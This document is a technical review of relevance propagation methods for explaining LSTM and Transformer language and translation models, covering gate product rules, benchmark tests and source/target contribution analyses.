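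All of this evidence consists of pictures the researchers chose. Belinkov and Glass (2018), in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*, list the study among those that display important words in selected examples, and note that such displays are difficult to evaluate and that evaluations often stop at a few examples. Arras and colleagues later wrote that the method "was validated only visually". A plausible picture can help a developer form a hypothesis about an error, but a method with a bad rule can also produce pictures that look plausible, especially to someone who already knows what went wrong.

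Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019), in *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, point out that a network computes its attention weights before it chooses the target word, so the weights would be the same for two alternative translations that correspond to different source words. (Their first author is Shuoyang Ding; Yanzhuo Ding led the 2017 study.) The 2017 relevance scores for the context vector and the decoder state have the same limitation, because the network also computes both of these before the choice.

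Ding, Xu and Koehn also had concerns about the mathematical soundness of LRP in attention models and used gradients instead. They tested their scores against sentence pairs in which people had marked which source and target words correspond. They measured the match by alignment error rate, which is lower for better matches.

For an LSTM network that translated German into English, the attention weights had an error rate of 42.8%. Gradient × Input had an error rate of 47.5%, but averaging its scores over several noisy copies of the input reduced this to 31.4%. These differences would be easy to miss in a few pictures. The test did not include LRP. It also covers only part of what the 2017 method explains, because human alignments provide no correct scores for a hidden state or for the influence of earlier target words.

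The 2017 study also used a single language pair. In *HalOmi*, Dale, Voita and colleagues (2023) later collected human annotations of omissions and unrelated content in 18 translation directions. They used these annotations to compare methods for detecting such errors and found that conclusions from a single language pair largely did not hold.

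## 2017–2020: Dividing relevance at the gates of recurrent networks

In 2017, two groups extended LRP to networks that multiply neuron activations. Ding and colleagues divided the relevance of a product in proportion to its two factors. Arras and colleagues, who were explaining an LSTM that classified movie reviews, assigned all the relevance to one factor.

The choice of how to divide relevance at a gate affects every explanation of a gated network. Each memory cell of an LSTM computes three products per word, one for each gate, so a 20-word sentence involves 60 products per cell. Every path from the last hidden state back to a word runs through at least one of these products.

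### Why a product has no natural division

Each input contributes to a weighted sum independently of the other inputs, whereas the effect of each factor in a product depends on the other factor.

If a gate has the value 0.5 and multiplies a signal of −0.4, the product is −0.2. Setting either factor to zero removes the whole −0.2, so leave-one-out assigns −0.2 to each factor. These add up to −0.4, which counts the product twice. Gradient × Input gives the same two values, because the derivative with respect to each factor is the other factor.

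LRP has to count it once. If $R_p$ is the relevance of the product, conservation requires

$$R_g + R_s = R_p$$

for the gate's share $R_g$ and the signal's share $R_s$. This is one equation with two unknowns, so the division needs some further principle. Ancona and colleagues had sent relevance through the products of an LSTM with ordinary gradients, which breaks the equation. For this reason Arras and colleagues, in their 2019 comparison of explanation methods, call those results for recurrent networks inconclusive.

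### Four rules

The signal-take-all rule of 2017 assigns all of the product's relevance to the signal and none to the gate ($R_s = R_p$, $R_g = 0$). Arras and colleagues argue that the gate still affects how much relevance the signal receives. A nearly closed gate makes the product small, so the product contributes little to the next weighted sum and receives little relevance to pass back. On this view, a gate regulates how much information passes but is not itself information.

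The proportional rule comes from the translation study. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) adopted a version of it for a reinforcement-learning method and also listed a half-and-half rule. Their formulas assume that both factors are positive. Arras and colleagues added the absolute-value rule for their comparison. It replaces each factor in the proportional formula with its absolute value.

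With $g$ for the gate, $s$ for the signal and a relevance of −0.2 for the product in the example, the rules give:

| Rule | Gate's share | Signal's share | Gate (0.5) | Signal (−0.4) |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Signal-take-all | $0$ | $R_p$ | 0 | −0.2 |
| Proportional | $\frac{g}{g+s}R_p$ | $\frac{s}{g+s}R_p$ | −1.0 | +0.8 |
| Absolute-value | $\frac{\lvert g\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}R_p$ | $\frac{\lvert s\rvert}{\lvert g\rvert+\lvert s\rvert}R_p$ | −0.11 | −0.09 |
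| Half-and-half | $0.5\,R_p$ | $0.5\,R_p$ | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Every row adds up to −0.2, so conservation cannot decide between the rules.

The proportional result is still odd. The gate's share is five times the available relevance, and the signal gets a positive share even though its minus sign is the only reason the product is negative. This happens because the denominator is small, at 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. If the signal were −0.49, the product would be −0.245, and the rule would assign −12.25 to the gate and about +12.0 to the signal. Sigmoid gates lie between 0 and 1 and tanh signals between −1 and 1, so any negative signal can come close to cancelling its gate.

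A stabiliser in the denominator limits the instability but absorbs relevance. In their sentiment experiments, Arras and colleagues had to raise it to 0.2 to get stable numbers with the proportional rule, while 0.001 was enough for the other rules. With 0.2, the example gives about −0.33 and +0.27, which add up to −0.07, so two-thirds of the relevance is lost.

The half-and-half rule comes from averaging over the two orders in which the factors can be set to zero. In each order, the factor zeroed first accounts for the whole change and the other for none, so each gets half on average. But the rule then passes the gate's half back to the words that set the gate, and each further product halves the signal's relevance again. After ten time steps, the forget gates would have received all but about a thousandth of the relevance of an early memory, even if every one of them had been fully open.

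### The deep Taylor argument

In their 2019 chapter on LSTMs, Arras and colleagues support signal-take-all with deep Taylor decomposition, a framework originally developed for ReLU networks. It treats a neuron's relevance as a function of the neurons below and approximates that function with a first-order expansion around a root point, a nearby set of input values where the function is zero. Each input's share of the relevance is the function's slope for that input at the root point, multiplied by the difference between the input's actual value and its value there.

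For a gated product, they use the model

$$\hat R_p(u_g, u_s) = \sigma(u_g)\,\tanh(u_s)\; c$$

Here $u_g$ and $u_s$ are the weighted sums of the gate and the signal before their activation functions, and $c$ is a constant that makes the model match the actual relevance. Since the sigmoid is never zero, the model is zero only where $u_s = 0$. The nearest root point therefore keeps $u_g$ and moves $u_s$ to zero. The two first-order terms are

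$$
\begin{aligned}
R_g &= \sigma'(u_g)\,\tanh(0)\; c\,(u_g - u_g) = 0\\
R_s &= \sigma(u_g)\,\tanh'(0)\; c\,(u_s - 0) = \sigma(u_g)\; c\; u_s
\end{aligned}
$$

The gate gets no relevance, as in the rule. But the signal's term contains $u_s$ where the full relevance contains $\tanh(u_s)$. The two are close for small signals. A signal of −0.4 comes from a sum $u_s$ of about −0.42, so the term is about 6% too large. For a sum of 2, tanh is 0.96, and the term is more than twice the relevance available to distribute. The argument is exact if the signal has no activation function or a ReLU. In a standard LSTM with saturated signals, it supports giving the gate no relevance, but it doesn't yield the amount that the rule gives the signal.

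The conclusion also depends on describing the gate by its weighted sum. If one writes the model in terms of the gate's value $g$, the product is also zero at $g = 0$. When the gate is 0.5 and the signal is −0.4, the nearest root point is still where the signal is zero, at a distance of 0.4. When the gate is 0.5 and the signal is −0.8, the nearest root point is where the gate is zero, at a distance of 0.5, and the same calculation gives all the relevance to the gate.

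A different root point leads to the proportional rule. Arjona-Medina and colleagues expand the product $x_1 x_2$ around the point $(a, a)$, which gives the first-order terms $a(x_1 - a)$ and $a(x_2 - a)$. As $a$ goes to zero, the ratio of these terms approaches $x_1 : x_2$, but the terms themselves also go to zero. For factors of 0.5 and 0.8 and $a = 0.01$, they are 0.0049 and 0.0079, which together make up about 3% of the product of 0.4. The rule uses their ratio to divide all of the relevance, even though almost all of the product is in the second-order term, which belongs to both factors jointly.

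Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, criticise the framework on this point. They prove that if the root points stay constant under small changes of the input, the scores take a form similar to Gradient × Input. If the root points vary with the input, one can justify any explanation. They also note that no set of axioms singles out the method, whereas four axioms uniquely determine Shapley values, a game-theoretic way of dividing credit.

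Their analysis mainly concerns ReLU networks. In these, the approximation can be arbitrarily wrong unless the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, where the network's slopes stay the same. In a small trained network, many root points lay outside that region. For smooth activation functions, they found that the recursion brings in higher-order derivatives, up to an order equal to the number of layers. These results don't refute signal-take-all, which can be adopted without the theory, but they mean that the derivation adds little to the original intuition about gates. The rule therefore has to be judged by experiment.

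### How relevance fades in the memory

With signal-take-all, one can calculate how much relevance an early word gets through the memory cell. Write $p_t = i_t a_t$ for the content that one cell adds at step $t$, so that

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + p_t$$

Let the final memory $c_T$ have the relevance $\kappa c_T$. The epsilon rule without a stabiliser gives $\kappa p_T$ to the new content and $\kappa f_T c_{T-1}$ to the product of forget gate and old memory. The forget gate takes nothing, so all of the second part goes to $c_{T-1}$. Repeating the step, Arras and colleagues arrive at

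$$R(p_{T-k}) = \kappa\,\big(f_T\, f_{T-1} \cdots f_{T-k+1}\big)\; p_{T-k}$$

Content from $k$ steps before the end has passed through $k$ forget gates, and each gate reduces its relevance. If every gate is 0.9, content from 20 steps back keeps 12% of its original weight. It keeps 82% if every gate is 0.99 and almost none if every gate is 0.5.

This fading is accurate, because unrolling the memory equation forward produces the same product of forget gates in front of $p_{T-k}$. The relevance therefore measures how much of the early content remains in the final memory. However, the derivation omits the connection from each hidden state to the next step's content, through which an early word can receive more relevance.

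Fading is a problem for someone who wants to give an early event full credit, as in reinforcement learning. For this purpose Arras and colleagues changed the network rather than the rule. Their first redesigned LSTM is

$$
\begin{aligned}
a_t &= k_a\,\sigma(W_a x_t + b_a)\\
i_t &= \sigma(U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
c_t &= i_t \odot a_t + c_{t-1}\\
o_t &= \sigma(U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
h_t &= o_t \odot k_h \tanh(c_t)
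\end{aligned}
$$

where $k_a$ and $k_h$ are fixed constants between 1 and 4. The forget gate is gone, so nothing fades. New content is always positive, so the memory never decreases and positive and negative contributions can't cancel in it. Negative biases keep the memory from filling up with small amounts of content at every step. The current input enters only through $a_t$, while the gates depend only on earlier hidden states.

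A second version also drops the output gate, because an output gate can block stored content and release it many steps later. The third has no gates and only adds up the content, so there is no product to divide. All three require training a new network, so they can't explain an existing LSTM. They may also need more memory cells for the same task, and the researchers left open how much the restrictions reduce accuracy.

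### Arithmetic with known answers

To test the rules on a task where the correct relevances are known, Arras and colleagues trained LSTMs to add or subtract two numbers in a longer sequence. Each position holds a number in one of two slots. Only numbers in one particular slot enter the calculation, and just two randomly chosen positions use that slot. For subtraction, the target is the first number minus the second, so the relevance of the first should rise with its value, and the relevance of the second should fall as its value rises.

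The networks were as small as possible, with one memory cell and 17 parameters. They trained on 10,000 sequences of 4 to 10 positions and were tested on 2,500 sequences of 13 or 14. For each task, the researchers kept 50 networks that had learned it almost perfectly, with a mean squared error below 0.0001. The addition task used positive and negative numbers, and the subtraction task only positive ones.

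The table shows how much of the relevance, in absolute value, went to the two correct positions. For subtraction, it also shows the correlation between each number and its relevance, which should be 100 for the first number and −100 for the second. All figures are averages over the 50 networks, in percent.

| Method | Addition: relevance on correct positions | Subtraction: relevance on correct positions | Correlation, first number | Correlation, second number |
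|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Signal-take-all | 99.95 | 99.3 | 98.5 | −99.3 |
| Proportional | 18.1 | 15.0 | 3.1 | −8.4 |
| Absolute-value | 18.0 | 15.1 | 1.2 | −23.0 |
| Half-and-half | 54.1 | 42.3 | 7.7 | −28.9 |
| Gradient × Input | 99.7 | 98.3 | 97.9 | −98.8 |
| Leave-one-out | 99.8 | 25.4 | 99.0 | −69.0 |
| Contextual decomposition | 99.9 | 49.4 | −25.9 | −50.0 |

Two positions make up about 15% of a sequence of 13 or 14, so spreading relevance evenly over all positions would match the proportional rule's 15.0% on subtraction. The absolute-value rule did no better, even though the terms in its denominator can't cancel, so numerical instability doesn't fully explain the result. Rules that send relevance into the gates spread it over every input that helps set them, including numbers that don't affect the answer.

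Addition is the easier task because a network can solve it without regard to order. For subtraction, it has to keep track of which number came first. Leave-one-out fails here, and the researchers suspect this is because blanking one of the two numbers produces a sequence unlike those in training, which always contained both. Contextual decomposition, which splits the forward computation instead of going backwards, also fails. They attribute this to its linear approximation, which is poor for saturated gates.

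The result is strong evidence against the other three product rules and weaker evidence for signal-take-all. Gradient × Input did almost as well, although it doesn't conserve relevance at products. The design also favours a rule that ignores gates, because a single-cell network has to pass the numbers through its signal. In the 2019 chapter, Arras and colleagues report that signal-take-all gets worse when the LSTM has more memory cells. They suggest that larger networks also use their gates to store the numbers' values. Practical LSTMs have hundreds of cells, so the 99% figure may not carry over to them.

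### Deleting words from movie reviews

The sentiment experiments used a larger network and real language. The classifier was a bidirectional LSTM with 60-dimensional word vectors and hidden states. It sorted sentences from movie reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive, with 46.3% accuracy on the test sentences. Its accuracy was 82.9% when the only classes were positive and negative.

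In 2017, Arras and colleagues repeated the deletion test from the 2016 topic classifier on this network, removing up to five words per sentence. LRP again outperformed squared gradients on both correctly classified and misclassified sentences. The version of LRP that redistributes the biases' share of relevance did slightly worse than the default, which lets the biases absorb it, so exact conservation didn't improve the explanations.

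The 2019 comparison used the same classifier and the same 1,849 test sentences of at least ten words. Arras and colleagues removed up to three words from each sentence and scaled the average change in accuracy so that 0 is the effect of deleting random words and 100 is the effect of deleting words chosen by leave-one-out, which scores each word by how much its removal changes the class's probability.

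| Method | Correct sentences, highest scores first | Misclassified sentences, lowest scores first |
|---|---:|---:|
| Signal-take-all | 97 | 49 |
| Proportional | 15 | 11 |
| Absolute-value | −1 | −1 |
| Half-and-half | −3 | 3 |
| Gradient × Input | 66 | 31 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |

Here signal-take-all clearly beats Gradient × Input, which it had only matched in the arithmetic task. The absolute-value and half-and-half rules are no better than chance. The scale favours leave-one-out because that method ranks words by running almost the same experiment as the test. With a single backward pass, LRP comes within three points of leave-one-out for supporting words, but it achieves only half of leave-one-out's effect for opposing words.

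Arras and colleagues also tested how signal-take-all treats negation. They built two-word phrases such as "not good" and averaged the relevance scores over 213 phrases that the network classed as negative. For the negative class, the negation word had a mean relevance of 2.5 and the positive word −1.4. So a negation word can receive relevance through the signal path, even though one might expect negation to work largely through gates. However, the sample contains only five negation words, which they chose because the network usually responded to them.

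### When a gate carries the information

The clearest failure of signal-take-all is in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards that may arrive long after the actions that earned them. Arjona-Medina and colleagues use an LSTM to predict the total reward from the whole sequence of states and actions. A contribution method then divides this prediction among the steps, and the program learns from the shares as if they were immediate rewards.

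LRP was one of three contribution methods they considered. They preferred a simpler one, in which the LSTM predicts the total reward at every step and each step is credited with the change in the prediction. LRP uses information from later in the sequence, which can give the redistributed rewards high variance. All their reported experiments, including those on 52 Atari games, use the differences between predictions, so the good results on delayed rewards are not evidence for their product rules.

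The 2019 chapter, which shares several authors with *RUDDER*, tests the rules in such a setting. In a one-dimensional game, an agent has to pick up a moneybag and then as many coins as it can. Coins count only once the agent has the moneybag, and the reward comes at the end of the game. Arras and colleagues trained the redesigned LSTM, without forget and output gates, to predict the reward, then applied three of the product rules.

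The signal-take-all rule assigned relevance to the coins but none to the moneybag. The network had stored the fact that the agent had the moneybag and used it to open the input gate of a cell that counted coins. The moneybag therefore affected the prediction only through a gate, and signal-take-all assigns no relevance to gates. The proportional and half-and-half rules both assigned relevance to the moneybag and to the moves that led to it, though a small amount of relevance stayed in the network and did not reach the inputs.

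The proportional rule works better here than in the earlier tests partly because the redesigned network has a sigmoid on both the gate and the signal. Both factors are positive, so their sum can't cancel, and the condition in *RUDDER* holds. The evidence is pictures of two game sequences, but the failure follows from the rule. In language, the same failure could affect any word that only determines whether the network stores or uses another word.

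### Finding the subject of a verb

Subject-verb agreement provides another test that needs no manual labels. After "the link provided by the editor above", the verb has to be singular because its subject is "link". In *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) trained networks to predict whether the next verb is singular or plural from the words before it. They checked whether the word with the highest relevance was the subject. Their LRP used the signal-take-all rule, which treats gates as fixed weights.

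On an LSTM, LRP picked the subject in 86% of the cases that the network predicted correctly. Leave-one-out also reached 86%, and Gradient × Input reached 73%. Always choosing the word directly before the verb would have scored 66%, and a random choice 27%. LRP scored 86% to 91% across the four gated architectures tested and was more consistent than leave-one-out, while Gradient × Input fell to 56% on one of them.

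Poerner and colleagues also mixed sentences from different online discussion groups into one document and checked whether the word each method ranked most relevant came from a text on the topic the network had predicted. On an LSTM, LRP succeeded in 79% of cases, compared with 60% for leave-one-out and 59% for Gradient × Input. A method that fits a simple linear model to thousands of short excerpts reached 83%. It did poorly on verbs, probably because its excerpts of at most six words are too short to connect a verb with a distant subject.

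These results support ignoring the gates, but the study didn't include the proportional product rule, so it doesn't compare product rules. The verb test also assumes that a network that gets the verb right has used the subject. But some sentences contain other clues. In "few if any events in history", the word "few" already shows that the verb is plural.

In *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, Hao (2020) instead assumed that signal-take-all was reliable and used it to test whether a language model identifies subjects. The model was an existing two-layer LSTM with 650 hidden neurons per layer. The starting relevance was the difference between the scores of two verb forms, such as "are" and "is", so the words' relevance scores explain the choice between the two forms rather than the absolute score of one.

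The subject had the largest relevance in 65% of the simplest sentences, such as "The senators laugh", but in only 16% of sentences like "The officers that the parents hate laugh". The model's accuracy on these two types was 100% and 69%. Across the ten sentence types, accuracy had a correlation of 0.65 with how often the subject had the largest relevance. Hao concludes that the model succeeds mainly by matching verbs with their subjects, and that it relies on spurious cues when another noun and verb come between the subject and its verb.

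Some of the exceptions make sense. In sentences like "The farmers smile and swim", the subject received the most relevance in only 25% of cases, but the model chose the right verb form 99% of the time. Much of the relevance went to the first verb and to "and". The first verb already has the right grammatical number, so the model can copy it.

The simplest sentences are harder to interpret. They contain only "The" and the subject before the verb, and "The" had the larger relevance in about a third of them, even though it doesn't indicate number. "The" does affect the model's behaviour, since capitalising the first word raised accuracy from 65% to 84% for sentences with a prepositional phrase, such as "The surgeon in front of the ministers laughs". Hao suggests that a capitalised "The" marks the noun after it as a likely subject. But if that were its only role, "The" would probably act by regulating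 how strongly the network stores the noun, and signal-take-all gives no relevance to that kind of influence. Deleting or replacing "The" in the simple sentences would help to show whether its relevance reflects a property of the model or an effect of the rule.

### Fifty nearly identical maps

The tests described so far involve a single decision per text. Tuckey, Broda and Russo (2019), in *Saliency Maps Generation for Automatic Text Summarization*, applied signal-take-all to a network that writes a summary word by word. The network, an LSTM encoder and decoder with attention, was trained on about 287,000 news articles and read up to 400 words of each. They also applied the rule to the attention mechanism, treating the attention weights as gates. For each article they computed 50 word-relevance maps, one for each of the first 50 words of the summary.

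The 50 maps for an article were almost the same. In one example, the maps for "the" and "investigation", which were 23 words apart in the summary, highlighted mostly the same input words. The maps did not highlight "video" in the article, although the word was central to that summary. The maps also had no visible relation to the attention weights, which changed greatly from one output word to the next. Removing all the relevance that flowed through attention hardly changed the maps.

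Tuckey and colleagues infer that most of the information reached the decoder directly from the encoder's final state, and that attention made only marginal adjustments. That would explain the similar maps, but the method may also have contributed. Their version of LRP divides each bias equally among the inputs, which adds relevance unrelated to the words. The network was also weak, producing summaries that picked up the general subject of an article but got facts wrong and soon began to repeat themselves.

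To check whether the maps reflected what the network used, they averaged the absolute relevance of each input word over the 50 maps. They then deleted the words with the highest averages and, separately, those with the lowest. For the article about the video, deleting the top 7% reduced the summary to a repeated placeholder for unknown words, while deleting the bottom 7% left it largely intact. For another article, the two deletions damaged the summary to a similar degree.

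The study gives examples of both outcomes but no count, so it doesn't show how often the maps were right. The maps that passed the check looked no more convincing than the ones that failed it.

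## 2019–2021: Source and target contributions in Transformer translation models

By 2019, the Transformer had become the dominant architecture for machine translation. Its attention heads multiply attention weights by value vectors, so LRP needs a rule for products, as it does for gated networks, along with rules for softmax and layer normalisation. Two studies led by Elena Voita applied LRP to Transformer translation models. The 2019 study scored attention heads, and the later one measured how much of each predicted word came from the source sentence and how much from the translation so far.

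### Which attention heads matter

Voita, Talbot and colleagues examined encoders with six layers of eight attention heads each in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019). They trained models to translate English into Russian, German and French on 2.5 million sentence pairs per language, and another English-Russian model on 6 million subtitle pairs.

The backward pass started at the highest logit, the score of the predicted word before the final softmax. It ran through the decoder into the encoder and stopped at the layer whose heads the researchers wanted to compare. To calculate a head's relevance, they summed the relevance of the neurons in its output, divided by the total for all heads in the layer, and averaged the result over every word the model generated for a set of test sentences. The propagation rules, including the proportional product rule that later did badly on arithmetic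 problems, came from the 2017 translation study.

In each layer, a few heads had much more relevance than the rest. Many of these were positional heads, which gave their largest attention weight to the same neighbouring position at least 90% of the time. Others followed grammatical relations. In the subtitle model, the best head for linking verbs to their subjects was right 77% of the time, compared with 45% for always guessing the most common relative position.

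In every model, one head in the first layer was far more relevant than the other heads in that layer and attended to rare words. In the subtitle model, it pointed to the rarest token in 66% of sentences that contained a token outside the 500 most common. Its average maximum attention weight was low, so ranking heads by how sharply they focus would not have identified it.

Voita and colleagues tested whether the other heads were needed by putting a gate on each head and continuing training with a penalty for every open gate. Removing 38 of the 48 encoder heads from an English-Russian model lowered its BLEU score by only 0.15, and removing 44 heads from the subtitle model lowered that model's score by 0.25. A model with 17 remaining heads still had heads for all the roles described above.

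The pruning experiment is good evidence that a few specialised heads are enough, but weaker evidence for the LRP scores, because the encoder kept learning during pruning and some surviving heads took over the roles of removed ones. The study also gives no figure for how well the LRP ranking predicted which heads would survive.

### Why a share requires conservation

A translation model predicts each word from the source sentence and the prefix, which is the part of the translation already written. Sometimes it produces a hallucination, a fluent translation unrelated to the source. Researchers usually attribute this to too much influence from the prefix, but they can't test that explanation with attention weights, because the decoder's weights over the source add up to 1, and so do its weights over the prefix, regardless of how much each influences the prediction.

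In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) proposed using LRP to measure how much the source and the target prefix each contribute to a prediction. Suppose the logit of the predicted word is 10. Deleting the source might lower it by 8, and deleting the prefix might lower it by 5. These effects add up to 13, so they can't be read as shares of the 10. LRP conserves relevance, so the relevances of all source and prefix tokens add up to 10. If the source tokens receive 6 and the prefix tokens 4, one can say that 60% of the logit came from the source.

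The relevances also have to be non-negative. Relevances of 15 and −5 add up to 10 as well, but it makes no sense to say that 150% of a prediction came from the source. The researchers therefore used the alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which passes relevance only to inputs with positive contributions. Starting from a total of 1, they define the shares at step $t$ as

$$R_t(\text{source}) = \sum_i R_t(x_i), \qquad R_t(\text{target}) = \sum_{j<t} R_t(y_j), \qquad R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{target}) = 1$$

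where $x_i$ are the source tokens and $y_j$ the target tokens already written. The first target word has no prefix, so its source share is 1.

### The backward pass through a Transformer

The alpha-beta rule covers weighted sums. For softmax, layer normalisation and residual connections, Voita and colleagues approximate each output neuron $f(x)$ by a first-order Taylor expansion that compares the actual input with a zero vector. The contribution of input $i$ to neuron $j$ is then

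$$z_{ij} = \frac{1}{n} f(0) + x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(x)$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs. The last term is Gradient × Input, and the first term divides the function's value at zero equally among the inputs. The alpha-beta rule then uses these contributions as if they came from a weighted sum.

For a residual connection, the formula is exact because the function only adds its two inputs. If the original vector contributes 3 to a neuron and the attention block contributes 1, the vector receives three quarters of the neuron's relevance and the block receives one quarter. If the block contributes −1 instead, the vector receives all of the relevance.

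Softmax is less straightforward because, when attention is very sharp, the division of relevance between scores hardly depends on which score was higher. With two attention scores of 10 and 0, for example, the weight for the higher score is almost exactly 1. The softmax curve is nearly flat there, so the gradient terms almost vanish. The value of softmax when both scores are zero is 0.5, and each score gets 0.25 of this, so the two receive nearly equal relevance.

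The decoder and encoder are separate stacks of layers, and every decoder layer receives the encoder's final states through cross-attention. As relevance moves back from the output, part of it leaves the decoder at each of these connections. In a decoder with three layers, for example, the top layer might send 0.3 of the total to the encoder, the middle layer 0.2 and the bottom layer 0.1. The remaining 0.4 reaches the prefix tokens, and the encoder's 0.6 passes down through its layers to the source tokens. The decoder's total shrinks from layer to layer, but the total over all source and prefix tokens stays at 1.

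As in the 2017 method, relevance stops at earlier target words, so the target share includes some indirect influence from the source.

### Patterns in English-French translation

The experiments used random subsets of the WMT14 English-French dataset, containing 1, 2.5, 5, 10, 20 and 30 million sentence pairs. Each result is an average over 1,000 sentence pairs of the same length, usually 20 source and 23 target tokens. The patterns were the same at three other lengths.

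They recorded the source share and the entropy of the source contributions, which is low when a few tokens have most of the relevance and high when many tokens have similar amounts. In the model trained on 1 million pairs, the source share declined as the translation got longer and fell sharply at the end-of-sentence token. The entropy rose until about two thirds of the way through the translation, then declined. It was very high for the final punctuation mark and the end-of-sentence token, so ending the translation seems to depend on the whole source sentence.

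The entropy of the target contributions also rose with the length of the prefix. Voita and colleagues interpret this as non-trivial use of longer contexts, but some of the increase could come simply from the longer prefix, since maximum entropy grows with the number of tokens.

The researchers then replaced the prefix with the beginning of an unrelated French sentence. The source share dropped at every position, even when the prefix was a single token, and the source entropy was high throughout. They conclude that the model tends to fall into a hallucination mode and does not recover. The drop fits this interpretation, but the experiment measured only relevance, not whether the continuations were unrelated to the source. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* supports the interpretation with a different method, which found no source contribution when a model hallucinated.

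One possible cause of hallucinations is exposure bias. In ordinary training, the model predicts each word from a correct prefix, but in use it predicts from its own earlier words, which may contain errors. Minimum risk training avoids this mismatch by scoring whole translations that the model generates, 50 per sentence in this study. Word dropout is a simpler remedy that replaces some training tokens, here 10%, with random ones.

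With random prefixes, the minimum risk training model had the highest source share and the most focused source contributions. Word dropout on the target side also raised the source share, while dropout on the source side lowered it. These results are the closest the study comes to testing the method, because a model should rely less on an input that was unreliable during training. With prefixes the model had generated itself, however, source-side dropout made no noticeable difference to the source share.

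Models trained on more data generally had higher source shares and lower source entropy. During training, the changes were not steady:

| Stage | Source share | Source entropy | Target entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, with most of the change | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Middle | Rises | Rises | Rises |
| Late, with little change | Falls | Rises | Falls |

With more training data, such as 20 million pairs, training had a further, slow stage in which both entropies fell. In a blog post about the study, *Source and Target Contributions to NMT Predictions*, Voita (2020) suggests that the model first learns something simple, such as word-by-word translation, and then begins to use broader context.

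The distribution of relevance over tokens was close to final after about 20,000 of roughly 57,000 training batches. The blog post gives 12,000 batches for the same result. *Analyzing Source and Target Contribution to NMT Predictions*, the page that accompanies the code, warns that the first released version contained an error and recommends the updated paper. That error may explain the difference.

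### Testing the pattern on other models

In *An Empirical study of Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation*, Tourni and Wijaya (2023) applied the method to models that learn partly or entirely without human translations. These models use back-translation, in which a model translates single-language text to create its own training pairs. Tourni and Wijaya tested English paired with French, Gujarati and Kazakh, and again found distinct training stages, which suggests that the stages don't depend on human translations.

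In another study, more training data did not raise the source share. For English and French, models trained with less data had high source shares, and models trained only on human translations had the lowest. A high source share did not indicate a better translation, as an English-French model with 22,000 translated pairs had a BLEU score of 31.1, compared with 41.8 for one with 23 million. All of these models were first trained on millions of single-language sentences, so the two studies are not directly comparable, but the effect of data size appears to depend on the training set-up.

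The Gujarati results are more puzzling. The models trained only with back-translation had the lowest source shares. Yet in both example sentences that Tourni and Wijaya print, the final Gujarati-English model of this kind copied the Gujarati source instead of translating it, and copying presumably depends heavily on the source. Two examples aren't conclusive, but they are a reason to check the shares by changing the source and observing the effect.

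### What happens to negative evidence

The reported shares depend on the rule that discards negative contributions. Suppose a neuron receives contributions of 6 and −5 from the source and 2 from the prefix. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the source gets 6 of the 8 positive units, or 75%. Including the negative contribution reduces the source's share to 1 of 3 units, or a third.

According to a footnote in the 2020 paper, the researchers chose this rule after looking at heatmaps of the contributions and finding that $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$ did not give reasonable patterns. That setting was a weak competitor because it counts negative contributions as support. Choosing a rule by how its heatmaps look also favours results the researchers expected, so it is harder to treat those results as confirmation.

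In the blog post, Voita notes that relevance propagation can be inaccurate for individual predictions, and compares only averages, making no claims about absolute values such as a typical percentage for the source. This limit is sensible, but averaging does not remove a systematic error. If extra training data changed how often positive and negative contributions cancel, the source share could change even if the net influence of the source did not.

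Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, identified a more general problem with positive-only rules. Under such a rule, one can write the backward step through each layer as multiplication by a matrix without negative entries. They prove that a long product of such matrices approaches, under mild conditions, a matrix of rank 1:

$$Z_1^+ Z_2^+ \cdots Z_k^+ \approx c\,\gamma^\top$$

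Multiplying this matrix by any starting relevance vector $v$ gives $c\,(\gamma^\top v)$. The result always points in the direction of $c$, and only its size depends on $v$. After enough layers, the explanation no longer depends on which output is being explained.

A small example shows how quickly the choice of starting neuron can stop affecting the result. Suppose each layer has two neurons. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30% to the second, while the second passes on 40% and 60%. After one layer, the first neuron below has 70% of the relevance if it all started at the first neuron, and 40% if it all started at the second. After three layers these shares are 58% and 56%, and after six they differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point. If some of the proportions passed down are negative, the differences need not shrink.

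Sixt and colleagues tested this on image classifiers by replacing the relevance at a late layer with random vectors. For the rule with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, different random vectors produced almost the same direction at the input, even in a network with six layers. The maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" in one picture were nearly identical. The epsilon rule without a stabiliser did not have this problem. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) argues that such maps represent the input information used in a decision and are not scores for the inputs.

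These experiments did not include translation models, and the theorem does not establish how fast relevance converges in a Transformer. However, *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2020) provides some evidence from an image Transformer, in which positive-only LRP gave approximately the same map for different classes.

The source shares varied between real and random prefixes, but changing the prefix also changes the neurons' values and therefore the matrices. A better test would keep the source and prefix fixed and compare the shares for two candidate words, such as a correct translation and a word that merely fits the prefix. If both words had the same source share, the share would describe the context, not why the model chose one word over the other.

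### Conservation inside attention

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* states that the method of Voita and colleagues does not conserve relevance layer by layer inside attention, and instead enforces the total afterwards by normalisation. An attention head multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. All four depend on the input, so these products are not linear in the input, although their 2020 paper calls every attention operation except softmax linear.

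Chefer and colleagues prove that a general propagation rule based on derivatives conserves relevance when a layer adds two inputs, but not in general when it multiplies them. Like Gradient × Input, the rule counts the product twice. Normalisation can restore the total, but it does not determine how much relevance each factor should receive.

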